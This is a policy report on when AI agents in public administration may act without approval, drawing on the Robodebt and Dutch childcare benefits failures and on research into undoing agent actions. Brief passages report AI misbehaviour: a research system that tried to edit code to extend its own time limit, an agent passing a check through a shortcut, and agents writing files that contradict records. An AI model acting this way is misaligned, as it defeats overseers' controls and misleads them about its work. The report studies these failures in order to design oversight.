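# Reversibility, audit trails, manual fallback and kill switches as conditions for AI agent autonomy

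## Automated decisions, AI agents and the four properties

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps officials make, decisions about people's rights, payments or duties. Welfare agencies and tax offices have run such systems for decades, mostly by writing rules into code. An AI agent is a newer kind of system in which a language model pursues a goal by planning and by using tools that change things outside it. Some of the older systems harmed people on a large scale, and public inquiries and audits later worked out how. Governments must now decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval, and those inquiries contain some of the most detailed evidence on how software that acts on the public fails.

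Caseworkers at a benefits office might read each claim, decide whose income counts, and calculate the payment by hand. If the office automated only the last step, so that a caseworker typed in the income and a program applied the published formula, the program would fall outside Canada's federal rules on automated decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that automates a calculation or applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. It includes software that replaces or assists judgement, even if the software only produces a score or summary that an official reads before deciding. The distinction can be hard to draw because a formula can depend on a judgement. In this example, the payment is correct only if the income figure belongs to the weeks that the claim covers.

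Some years later the office hands whole cases to an agent. A manager gives it a goal, such as "process the reported changes of circumstance", and access to the case files, the tax authority's income records, the letter system and the payment ledger. Each request the agent makes to one of these systems is a tool call. Some tool calls only read data, while others change an amount or send a letter. The agent chooses which records to open, and whether to ask about a gap in somebody's earnings or make an assumption about it.

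Definitions of "agent" vary. *Agentic AI* (2026), by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, points to around ten in a single OECD report. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) also counts simple rule-following programs as agents. The hard questions about approval come from agents that plan.

Autonomy is the range of actions a system may take without a person approving each one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that a more capable agent need not have more. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act that an agent's tools give it. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised, while an agent with dozens of tools may have little autonomy because it asks before every step. Their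 five levels describe the person's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

A gate is a rule that withholds a level of autonomy until the agent and the office around it meet stated conditions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* proposes a simple gate, under which a person should confirm any action that changes something, by sending, approving, spending or updating a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) extended the government's AI standard to agents in June 2026, and it wants a person to approve certain actions beforehand, including payments and entitlements. A drawback of strict gates is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

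### The four properties

Suppose the benefits agent misreads a batch of tax records and cuts the payments of 400 families. The amount of harm depends on four properties of the system and the office, and having one does not guarantee the others.

Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost somebody can undo the effects of an action. Staff may be able to put the old amounts back in the ledger within minutes, which is restoration, a return to the state before the action. A family that has already missed its rent can get only compensation, a further action, such as a back payment, that makes up for an effect without erasing it. The Government of Canada defines reversibility more loosely in its agent guide and lists previews and approvals among the controls that provide it. Those controls prevent mistakes but can't undo a wrong payment that has already gone out.

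Staff need an audit trail to find the 400 families before they can restore anything. An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider, such as an auditor or a tribunal hearing one family's appeal, reconstruct what happened, who or what did it, on which data and under which rule. If a ledger keeps old values but not reasons, staff can reverse a change but can't tell from the ledger whether they should.

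Manual fallback means having enough staff, skills, records and authority to do the work if the automated system is wrong or switched off. Authority is easy to forget. A caseworker who can see that a payment is wrong cannot act as a fallback if the software doesn't let them correct it.

A kill switch halts a system, or part of it, without relying on the system to comply. Cutting off the agent's access to the payment ledger is a kill switch, but sending the agent a message to stop is not, because the agent has to act on it. The Digital Transformation Agency groups kill switches with rollback, as means to halt operations and return to the last safe state, but halting and restoring are separate functions. Halting the agent on Tuesday night protects the 401st family but doesn't help the first 400. If the office has no manual fallback, halting the agent may also leave every other claimant unpaid,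 which would give managers a strong reason to leave it running.

### Where the discretion goes

Fixed-rule systems and agents both take over work from caseworkers, but they move the caseworker's judgement to different places. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials once awarded student grants. The officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. As they took over more functions, the department had to formalise its assessments. Eventually the software made nearly all the decisions, and the discretion had passed to the people who designed it. The designers' choices could be as questionable as the officials' had been, but they were written down in one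 place and applied in the same way to everyone with the same data.

With an agent, the designers also lose much of that discretion. Passi and Singh (2026) write in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, that someone who gives an agent a goal delegates both the action and the discretion, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. Neither the manager of the benefits office nor a programmer decided that a gap in earnings means unreported work. The agent may decide that while handling one file, and may decide differently in the next.

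Overseeing AI agents means catching different errors from those of hand-coded systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) places US state benefit platforms such as Florida's ACCESS among hand-coded systems, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules. A wrongly coded rule causes the same error in every case it applies to, so an office that finds the error can, with decent records, correct the rule and rerun it on the same files. An agent's error, by contrast, may not recur in similar cases. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that governments must move from evaluating decisions afterwards towards monitoring agents and intervening while they run.

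*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) measured how agents use discretion in public-service work. The researchers built four folders of realistic records, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward plan, and planted problems such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. They ran ten language models 2,400 times. With open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to write a summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs, but in half of the runs they never read the records.

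Those rates will not hold for the agents that offices can buy in late 2026, because the ten models were mostly small or more than a year old. The agents also could not ask users questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they stated that they needed an instruction. The differences between models are more instructive. Under identical open-ended instructions, one model produced output in none of its runs and another did so in 90%. An office that chooses a model is therefore also choosing how its discretion will work, without seeing this written anywhere. Activity did not guarantee quality. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

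### The goal-plan-execution gap

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The gap can arise when the model turns the goal into a plan, because it may misread the person's intent or fill in missing details with assumptions. It can also arise when the agent carries out the plan through its tools, because a tool may fail or the agent may take a shortcut. Better models make both kinds of failure rarer, but people then stop looking for them, so the remaining failures are harder to notice.

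In one example from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps. A benefits agent could likewise arrive at a correct payment by copying last month's figure for a family whose income happened not to change. Anyone who checked only the amounts would approve the method until the family's income changed. The case shows that a correct output is weak evidence of a sound procedure, though one laboratory's experience can't establish how often agents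 take such shortcuts.

Passi and Singh list four components that oversight needs if it is to work:

- Knowledge: the supervisor understands what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the supervisor can see and interpret the intermediate steps, the assumptions and the tool use as well as the result.
- Control: the supervisor can direct the work, for instance by limiting tools and data or forbidding certain actions.
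- Intervention: the supervisor can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent in time.

Intervention depends on the other three properties. A pause button is useless to somebody who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. People are then blamed for failures they had no real chance of catching.

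A supervisor needs these components, and the four properties help to provide them. An audit trail supports observation, and a kill switch permits intervention. Reversibility gives even a late intervention some value. Manual fallback supports knowledge, because people who still do some of the work themselves are better able to recognise when an agent has done it badly.

### What inquiries can and cannot show

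The best-documented failures of government software come from four countries.

- Robodebt: between 2016 and 2020 Australia's welfare agency claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people, largely by assuming that they had earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts.
- The Dutch childcare benefits affair: the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their allowances back.
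- Horizon: the British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over shortfalls that its accounting software had reported in error, 736 of them by the count that Ng (2025), in *Robogovt*, gives.
- Phoenix: Canada's federal pay system, launched in 2016, paid many public servants too much, too little or nothing.
- Queensland Health: a new payroll system in 2010 did much the same to the Australian state's hospital staff.
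- The HMRC Child Benefit case: in 2025 Britain's tax authority stopped payments to thousands of families after travel records wrongly suggested that they had left the country.

Inquiries and audits can uncover what an institution's own account leaves out or misstates. Statutory inquiries such as royal commissions have coercive powers of investigation (Prasser, 2023), so they can demand internal documents and sworn testimony and establish the order of events. These powers mattered in the Robodebt case, where the department strenuously resisted requests for information and Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) had to rely on published sources. Australia's Ombudsman had investigated in 2017 and published a report that the press read as sympathetic to the department, which then used it to defend itself. The Royal Commission later found that senior officials had set out to mislead and impede the Ombudsman.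 Without the commission, the 2017 report might still be accepted as a fair account.

The method is still biased towards failures. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) describes inquiries as a response to high-profile failures, disasters and abuses, so the method leaves out systems that worked. Inquiry findings are therefore good evidence of how failures happen, but poor evidence of how often they happen. An inquiry can show that a missing safeguard let a particular harm grow, but not how many systems lack the same safeguard and have never hurt anyone, or how many failed despite having it.

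Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were to people who received them among many others. The crisis-management scholar Paul 't Hart complains in The Mandarin's *Paul 't Hart on why royal commissions fall short on policy learning* that looking for culprits can crowd out the search for causes. Eburn and Dovers, in *Learning lessons from disasters*, count more than 50 Australian inquiries into fires, floods and other emergencies over 75 years, and doubt that another quasi-judicial review will reveal how to prevent the next disaster. What an inquiry can teach also depends heavily on the purpose ministers give it. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* (2025) distinguishes policy change, lesson learning, reconciliation and forensic investigation as possible core purposes, and an inquiry focused on one of these may only partly answer questions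 about software design.

These cases are also hard to apply to agents because they mostly concern software without machine learning. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select claims for checking, but Robodebt ran on simple inference and Horizon was an accounting system. Generalising from one kind of software to another is a common mistake. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

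Lessons from earlier automated systems about the people affected and the staff who run them plausibly apply to AI agents too. A family that has missed its rent is in the same position whether a formula or a language model cut its payment, and an office that has dismissed its experienced caseworkers lacks them in either case. Ng traces the disasters to deliberate choices by politicians and public servants to buy faulty technology and use it at scale on vulnerable people. They could make the same choices about agents. Inquiry findings on repayment, evidence that a court can test, keeping skilled staff and officials who ignore warnings therefore deserve weight in deciding how much autonomy to give an agent.

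Claims about the agent's own behaviour need separate evidence, from experiments and from incidents involving agents. An inquiry into a fixed-rule system cannot establish whether an agent can undo a chain of actions across several tools, or whether a log of its steps explains why it took them. Stopping a system raises questions about both the people in charge and, in the case of an agent, its own behaviour. Clarke and colleagues report that Robodebt continued for three years after ample evidence had accumulated against it. That was a failure of the people in charge, since the software could not prolong its own operation. An agent may be able to do so. Passi and Singh recount that when the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

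## Undoing a wrong government decision

A demand for money seems like one of the easier government decisions to undo, because a tribunal can cancel the debt and the agency can pay back what it has collected. Those powers make the decision legally reversible. Practical reversibility is harder to achieve, because the person must end up roughly where they would have been without the decision, and soon enough for that to matter.

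A wrong decision by an official or a program can take legal effect as a debt or a stopped payment, money can change hands, and the person can start to miss rent, borrow or fall ill before anyone corrects it. Someone has to notice the error, and someone with authority has to correct it. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair stalled at different stages of this process, and in late 2026 people in both countries are still waiting for parts of the correction.

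### How Robodebt turned a yearly figure into a debt

Australian income support is calculated each fortnight from what recipients declare they earned, so that somebody who loses a job gets help in the weeks without a wage. The tax office held the total each employer had paid a person over a year, or over whatever period the employer had stated. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, spread that total evenly over the fortnights. If a person had declared less than the average in any fortnight, the department inferred that they had under-reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out this procedure step by step.

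Suppose a warehouse worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then had no work for the remaining 13. She claimed benefits only while she was out of work, and correctly declared no earnings. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when she claimed benefits. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The department would then conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With a 10% penalty, it would demand A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the months when she worked, but that doesn't help her because she claimed no benefit then.

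Income averaging gives the right answer for people on a steady wage, but the error is worst for those whose earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Officials had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, usually after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real income.

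The department knew how unreliable the method was before the scheme began. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the Royal Commission's findings, *Robodebt Royal Commission*. That percentage includes small differences as well as large ones, so it doesn't show how many people owed nothing.

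### Taking staff out of the checks

Data-matching with the tax office was not new. According to the Royal Commission's preface and overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), staff used to pick out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department might raise a debt only after these steps.

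Robodebt's planners proposed 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, and the savings they had promised depended on doing nearly all of them without staff. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of reviews its officers had previously done in a year. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

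Recipients now had to disprove the debt by documenting earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not respond, and the scheme's rules called for averaging when there was no response.

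A reply could be just as damaging. The warehouse worker might log on, see her employer's name next to A$26,000, and confirm the figure because it was correct. The department would then average it over the period her employer had stated, without having warned her. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those put through the online system. Its notices did not explain how it had calculated the debts, which made them very hard to contest.

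The department then moved quickly to collect the money. It took instalments out of current benefits, put former recipients on repayment plans, seized tax refunds and hired debt collectors, from whom some people first learned of their supposed debts. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026), the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people over the life of the scheme, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That averages a little under A$2,000 each, which is a lot of money to somebody on income support.

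Some of the consequences were not financial. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the Royal Commission. According to the summary published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the commission knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters and was confident that there had been others. There is no reliable count. Other witnesses described long-lasting anxiety, shame at being treated as cheats and a loss of faith in government. The calls also harmed the staff who took them. One reported hearing suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

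### Warnings that changed single cases

Officials had legal warnings from the beginning. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, was advised by its own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and assured ministers that the way income was assessed would not change.

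By January 2017, newspapers were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain what averaging was doing. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had been raising concerns since early 2016, emailed the head of the department directly. The department paused the online system that month, adjusted it, and restarted it after the Ombudsman's report in April. The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the first online version and 928,751 under the two versions that followed, so about four-fifths of the reviews came after the problem was public.

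Tribunals were setting debts aside throughout this period. On 8 March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal concluded that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It complied with the tribunal's decisions in the cases it lost and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning that someone with the same kind of debt had won. Legal reversibility worked for the person who appealed but did nothing for the hundreds of thousands who did not, and the commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this kind.

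The departments set aside later warnings too. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised. In early 2019 Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section about legality from a follow-up report. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, took her case to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. A second applicant, Deanna Amato, sued in June.

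The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The minister learned of this advice only five weeks later, and on 19 November the government announced an end to debts based solely on averaging. Amato's case then ended in a settlement and a court declaration that matched the Solicitor-General's advice.

Both inertia and concealment contributed to this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the four other people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Most of the people who let the scheme continue did something less dramatic, such as leaving an advice in draft or treating a tribunal's reasoning as relevant only to the case in front of it. Through actions like these, an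 office can correct individual cases for years without changing the rule, even if none of its officials are corrupt.

### Refunds in 2020, compensation in 2028

Refunding the money was the quick part. In May 2020 the government said it would repay what it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and cancel what people had not yet paid. According to the commission, it reimbursed A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It could do this in bulk because the debts shared one defect, so nobody had to find out how much each person had really earned in a given fortnight.

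Compensation for the harm has taken much longer. Recipients started a class action on the day the government announced the end of averaging, and a judge approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a stronger claim, that particular officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two recipients sought to appeal against the first settlement in September 2024. The parties agreed on a new settlement in 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier sums, and up to A$60 million to distribute it. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

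Registered claimants who qualify can choose between a faster fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those from whom the government collected money on an averaged debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything further. People who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them some loss. Individually assessed payments are capped at A$50,000 for psychiatric injury and A$20,000 for some other non-economic loss. As of October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave March 2027 as the expected end of the fixed payments and mid-2028 as the start of the individually assessed ones. Somebody whom the department wrongly billed in late 2016 may have recovered the money in 2020, received a share of the first settlement in 2022, and still be waiting for a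 psychiatric injury payment almost twelve years after the letter.

The individual route also brings back the burden of proof in a milder form. One objector told the court that people in severe hardship at the time often couldn't afford the medical help that would now count as evidence. Justice Beach found the arrangement fair, given that the sum was finite and that people who can't document their losses get a fixed payment. He also said of the suffering as a whole that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate". The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

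The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the Royal Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the costs at about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the second settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of a family's childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards, so a parent may have to repay some of it in an ordinary year. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the 2020 report of a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials under oath, describes how these corrections became ruinous. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, a parent who could not account for part of the costs lost the allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not show that they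 had paid €300 of their own share might have to repay all of it. Officials also stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents on suspicion of fraud and refused ordinary payment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected the averaging used in Robodebt, although the department ignored their reasoning. In the Netherlands, however, the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Until then, Dutch parents could appeal correctly, on time and with good evidence, and still lose, so even legal reversibility was missing. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), blamed the government, parliament and the courts.

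The recovery operation that followed is ambitious. According to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), it aims to recognise the injustice, compensate for the authority's mistakes, pay for damage, and help families move beyond what happened. It covers children, former partners and surviving relatives as well as parents. About 69,500 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. Anyone the operation recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000, whatever the original debt.

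Assessing the applications took until the end of 2025, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. By then the average victim had received €40,400. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to official answers published in March by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Officials expected the total to be no more than €11.6 billion and intended to finish in 2027. That €6.9 billion is about €100,000 for every parent who applied. This is a poor measure of efficiency because the operation also helps other relatives, but it gives an idea of how expensive it can be to undo a decision about a few thousand euros of childcare.

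Many parents are still going through the compensation process. Those whose losses exceeded the standard compensation can claim for additional damage through more than one procedure. When members of parliament asked how many parents were in several procedures at once, officials said they could not work it out in the time they had to reply. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that handles such claims, attributes part of its higher-than-expected costs to the number of documents the ministry wants as proof of damage. In March 2026 the ministry was still updating parliament on the release of parents' own case files (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

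By the summer of 2026 the operation faced complaints from two directions. On 3 July the state secretary told parliament in another *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) that the operation was moving towards completion. He or she also responded to questions about a recent Council of State ruling and about reports in the newspaper NRC that some people might have received too much. That month the Midden-Nederland district court announced that it would not follow the Council of State and had imposed penalty payments in the recovery operation.

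### Why correcting takes longer than deciding

Averaging was fast because it left information out. The program divided one figure from the tax office, whereas a correct decision required the person's pay for each fortnight. Automation removed almost all the work of making the decision but did not make those pay records easier to find. Anyone who later wants to know what the person really owed has to collect them, which gets harder with each year of delay as payslips are lost and employers close.

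Working out what somebody has lost is harder still. A refund requires only a record of what the person paid. To compensate them for an eviction, an assessor has to establish that it happened, that the debt contributed to it, and how much money would make up for it. The original decision did not depend on any of this, so no file contains it. The person has to supply the evidence to the government that caused the harm, and that evidence is often about the worst period of their life.

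Flat payments, such as the €30,000 in the Netherlands and the A$1,750 in Australia, reach people without a long inquiry into their circumstances, but the amount is wrong in many individual cases. A generous sum overpays some people, which is the complaint the NRC reports raised. A small one underpays, and several Australian claimants objected that the money did not reflect what they had been through. Because waiting is part of the harm, an early flat payment with the option of a fuller claim still seems a better default than assessing everyone first, even though some people will get more than they lost.

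In Australia, the long delay came before the correction. The government took almost three years after the public outcry of January 2017 to end averaging, then only six months to announce refunds. Better refund software would have made little difference, because officials were still defending the debts. In the Netherlands, the delay came after the government accepted that it had done wrong, when individual assessments took years. An office that wants its decisions to be reversible in practice therefore needs a way to make itself admit errors, as well as the staff and records to repair them.

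### An illustrative model of the harm

A simple formula brings these quantities together. It is illustrative, and nobody has estimated its terms for either case.

Total harm = n × e × (h × d + r + i)

- n is the number of decisions.
- e is the error rate, the share of those decisions that are wrong.
- h is the harm that a wrong decision does per day while it stands.
- d is the number of days until correction.
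- r is the cost of correcting one case, including the person's own time.
- i is the harm that remains after the correction.

In this hypothetical example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 20% of them are wrong. Each wrong decision takes A$2,000 from somebody who owes nothing. Until the money is returned, that person suffers a further A$4 of harm a day from borrowing, late fees, missed purchases and worry. Correction takes 1,200 days, roughly the time from January 2017 to the Robodebt refund announcement, and costs A$600 per case. The harm that remains after correction averages A$3,000 per case, because most people recover fully but a few lose a home or their health.

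For each wrong decision, h × d is A$4,800. Adding r and i brings the harm to A$8,400, or A$168 million across 20,000 wrong decisions. This total excludes the A$2,000 debt itself because the agency has by now refunded all A$40 million it took from these people. The remaining harm is more than four times the amount refunded, and in that sense a refundable debt can be irreversible in practice.

With correction after 30 days instead of 1,200, h × d would fall from A$4,800 to A$120. The real gain would probably be larger, because the formula treats i as independent of d, when long delays increase it. A family that can catch up on one late rent payment may lose its home after a year of them. Delay can also increase n, since at 20,000 notices a week, each month the system keeps running adds more than 80,000 people to those at risk. A stopped benefit, as in the HMRC case, may also have a much higher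 h than a debt payable in instalments.

The formula's weakest term is i. Averaging A$3,000 over 20,000 people treats a death as a large number that many small recoveries can dilute, which poorly describes a family's loss. The average also hides who bears the harm. An agency using the formula to compare two designs should examine the worst cases separately, and should not accept a design merely because its average is low.

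The easiest term for an agency to reduce may be h, because the agency can leave the money where it is while a decision is in doubt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while somebody is reviewing or disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. The government accepted all its recommendations, at least in principle. Such a pause would have helped the warehouse worker if she had realised that the A$6,435 was wrong and said so. It would not have helped people who never saw the letter, and in the 2015 pilots most recipients did not respond. To protect them, the department would have had to obtain real evidence of a debt before collecting anything, as its compliance officers used to do by writing to employers.

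## Undoing an agent's action

An agent's mistake often starts as a change to a file, a setting or a database row. These are easier to fix than a missed rent payment or an illness because a computer can keep an exact copy of the earlier version. If the benefits agent wrongly cuts 400 payments, staff may be able to restore the records from such a copy, provided someone notices before the next payment run.

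### Five ways to undo a change

A snapshot is a copy of a file, disk or database at one moment. Restoring one is the most general way to undo an agent's action because it doesn't require understanding what the agent did. It fails if the copy is missing, out of date, or stored where the agent can delete it too. Restoring also takes human work. Under the UK Ministry of Justice's written procedure, engineers confirm that the live database is empty, find the right snapshot, make two changes to the configuration and check the recovered data. They then remove a setting that would let the next deletion go ahead without a final snapshot.

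Version history keeps every saved change separately, so staff can reverse one and leave the rest. Programmers mostly use Git, in which each saved set of changes is a commit. Git can't restore a file that nobody committed.

Databases offer transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The benefits agent might lower a payment and record its reason in one transaction; if the second step fails, the database discards the first as well. A program can cancel a transaction only before committing it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) met this problem with a tool for SQLite, a small and widely used database. The tool committed each change before reporting back to the agent, so a cancel command sent afterwards did nothing.

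When the original state cannot be restored, an agent or a person can compensate, for instance by cancelling a booking or sending a corrected letter. Cancelling may incur a fee, and a corrected letter helps only people who read it.

The last method is to delay the effect. Railway (2026), a cloud company that hosts customers' databases, holds a deleted storage volume for 48 hours before erasing it. An office could similarly hold outgoing letters for an hour. Delay fails if nobody checks the action in time, and delaying a payment harms anyone who needs it.

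None of these methods can retrieve information that an outsider has already read. If the agent emails a claimant's medical details to her landlord, staff can delete the message from every server they control, but the landlord will still know what it said. The methods also can't reverse what an outsider does with the information. A landlord who reads that the claimant's benefit has stopped may start eviction proceedings, and staff can't withdraw those by restoring the ledger.

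### How a restore can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent wrongly edits the second paragraph of a case note at ten o'clock, and at eleven a caseworker adds a new phone number to the fifth paragraph. At noon somebody spots the agent's error and restores the snapshot from just before ten. This removes the error but also deletes the phone number.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with small text files and compared three ways of recovering. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later edit every time. Restoring the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since kept the later edit but left the agent's error for a person to fix. The third method, a three-way merge, compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's changes. This worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when both had changed the same line, the merge also left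 the file for a person to fix.

The usual way to undo a Git commit moves the history back by one step. If a colleague had committed something after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. In the SQLite test, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table, including that row. The database then matched its original state, so a simple before-and-after check would have passed the recovery despite the lost row.

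A conditional reversal avoids this. The program sets a payment back to £120 only if it still stands at the £90 the agent entered. In the SQLite tests, this restored the old value if nobody had changed the row since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the row alone. All these trials made the edits one after another on artificial data, so they don't show what happens when a person and an agent write at the same moment, which is likely in a busy office.

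### Five classes of action

Exact restoration, in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, has three requirements:

- Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full before the action.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A good log may meet the first requirement but neither of the other two. Five classes based on these requirements are intended to help decide what an agent may do unasked. The examples from the benefits office are illustrative.

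| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a claimant's tax record |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Changing a private draft after saving the old text |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Booking an interpreter who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
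| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Locking a claimant out of her online account |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Sending her medical details to the wrong person |

An action takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. R2 requires that the cost be bounded and knowable, so even some refundable actions fail to meet it. The government could refund a Robodebt payment, but it could not have said beforehand how much harm the demand would do to the person who received it, so a debt notice of that kind would not qualify as compensable.

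The boundary of R4 is less clear. Deliberately sending content to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete the message later. But if an agent changes a shared document and the software automatically notifies the document's followers, the classification depends only on whether the document can be restored. Some followers may act on the notification, which the third requirement is meant to exclude.

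### Rating 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They labelled 333 as having no effect, 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything were therefore labelled irreversible. These figures count the tools available, and an agent may call some of them thousands of times and others never.

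MCP already lets developers attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data, may destroy data, or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their reversibility classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the classifications differed for 118. The hints were stricter for 85 of these and laxer for 33. Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had hints marking them as read-only. All 13 compensable tools in the comparison differed, because no combination of hints can express that an action can be remedied, but with some loss.

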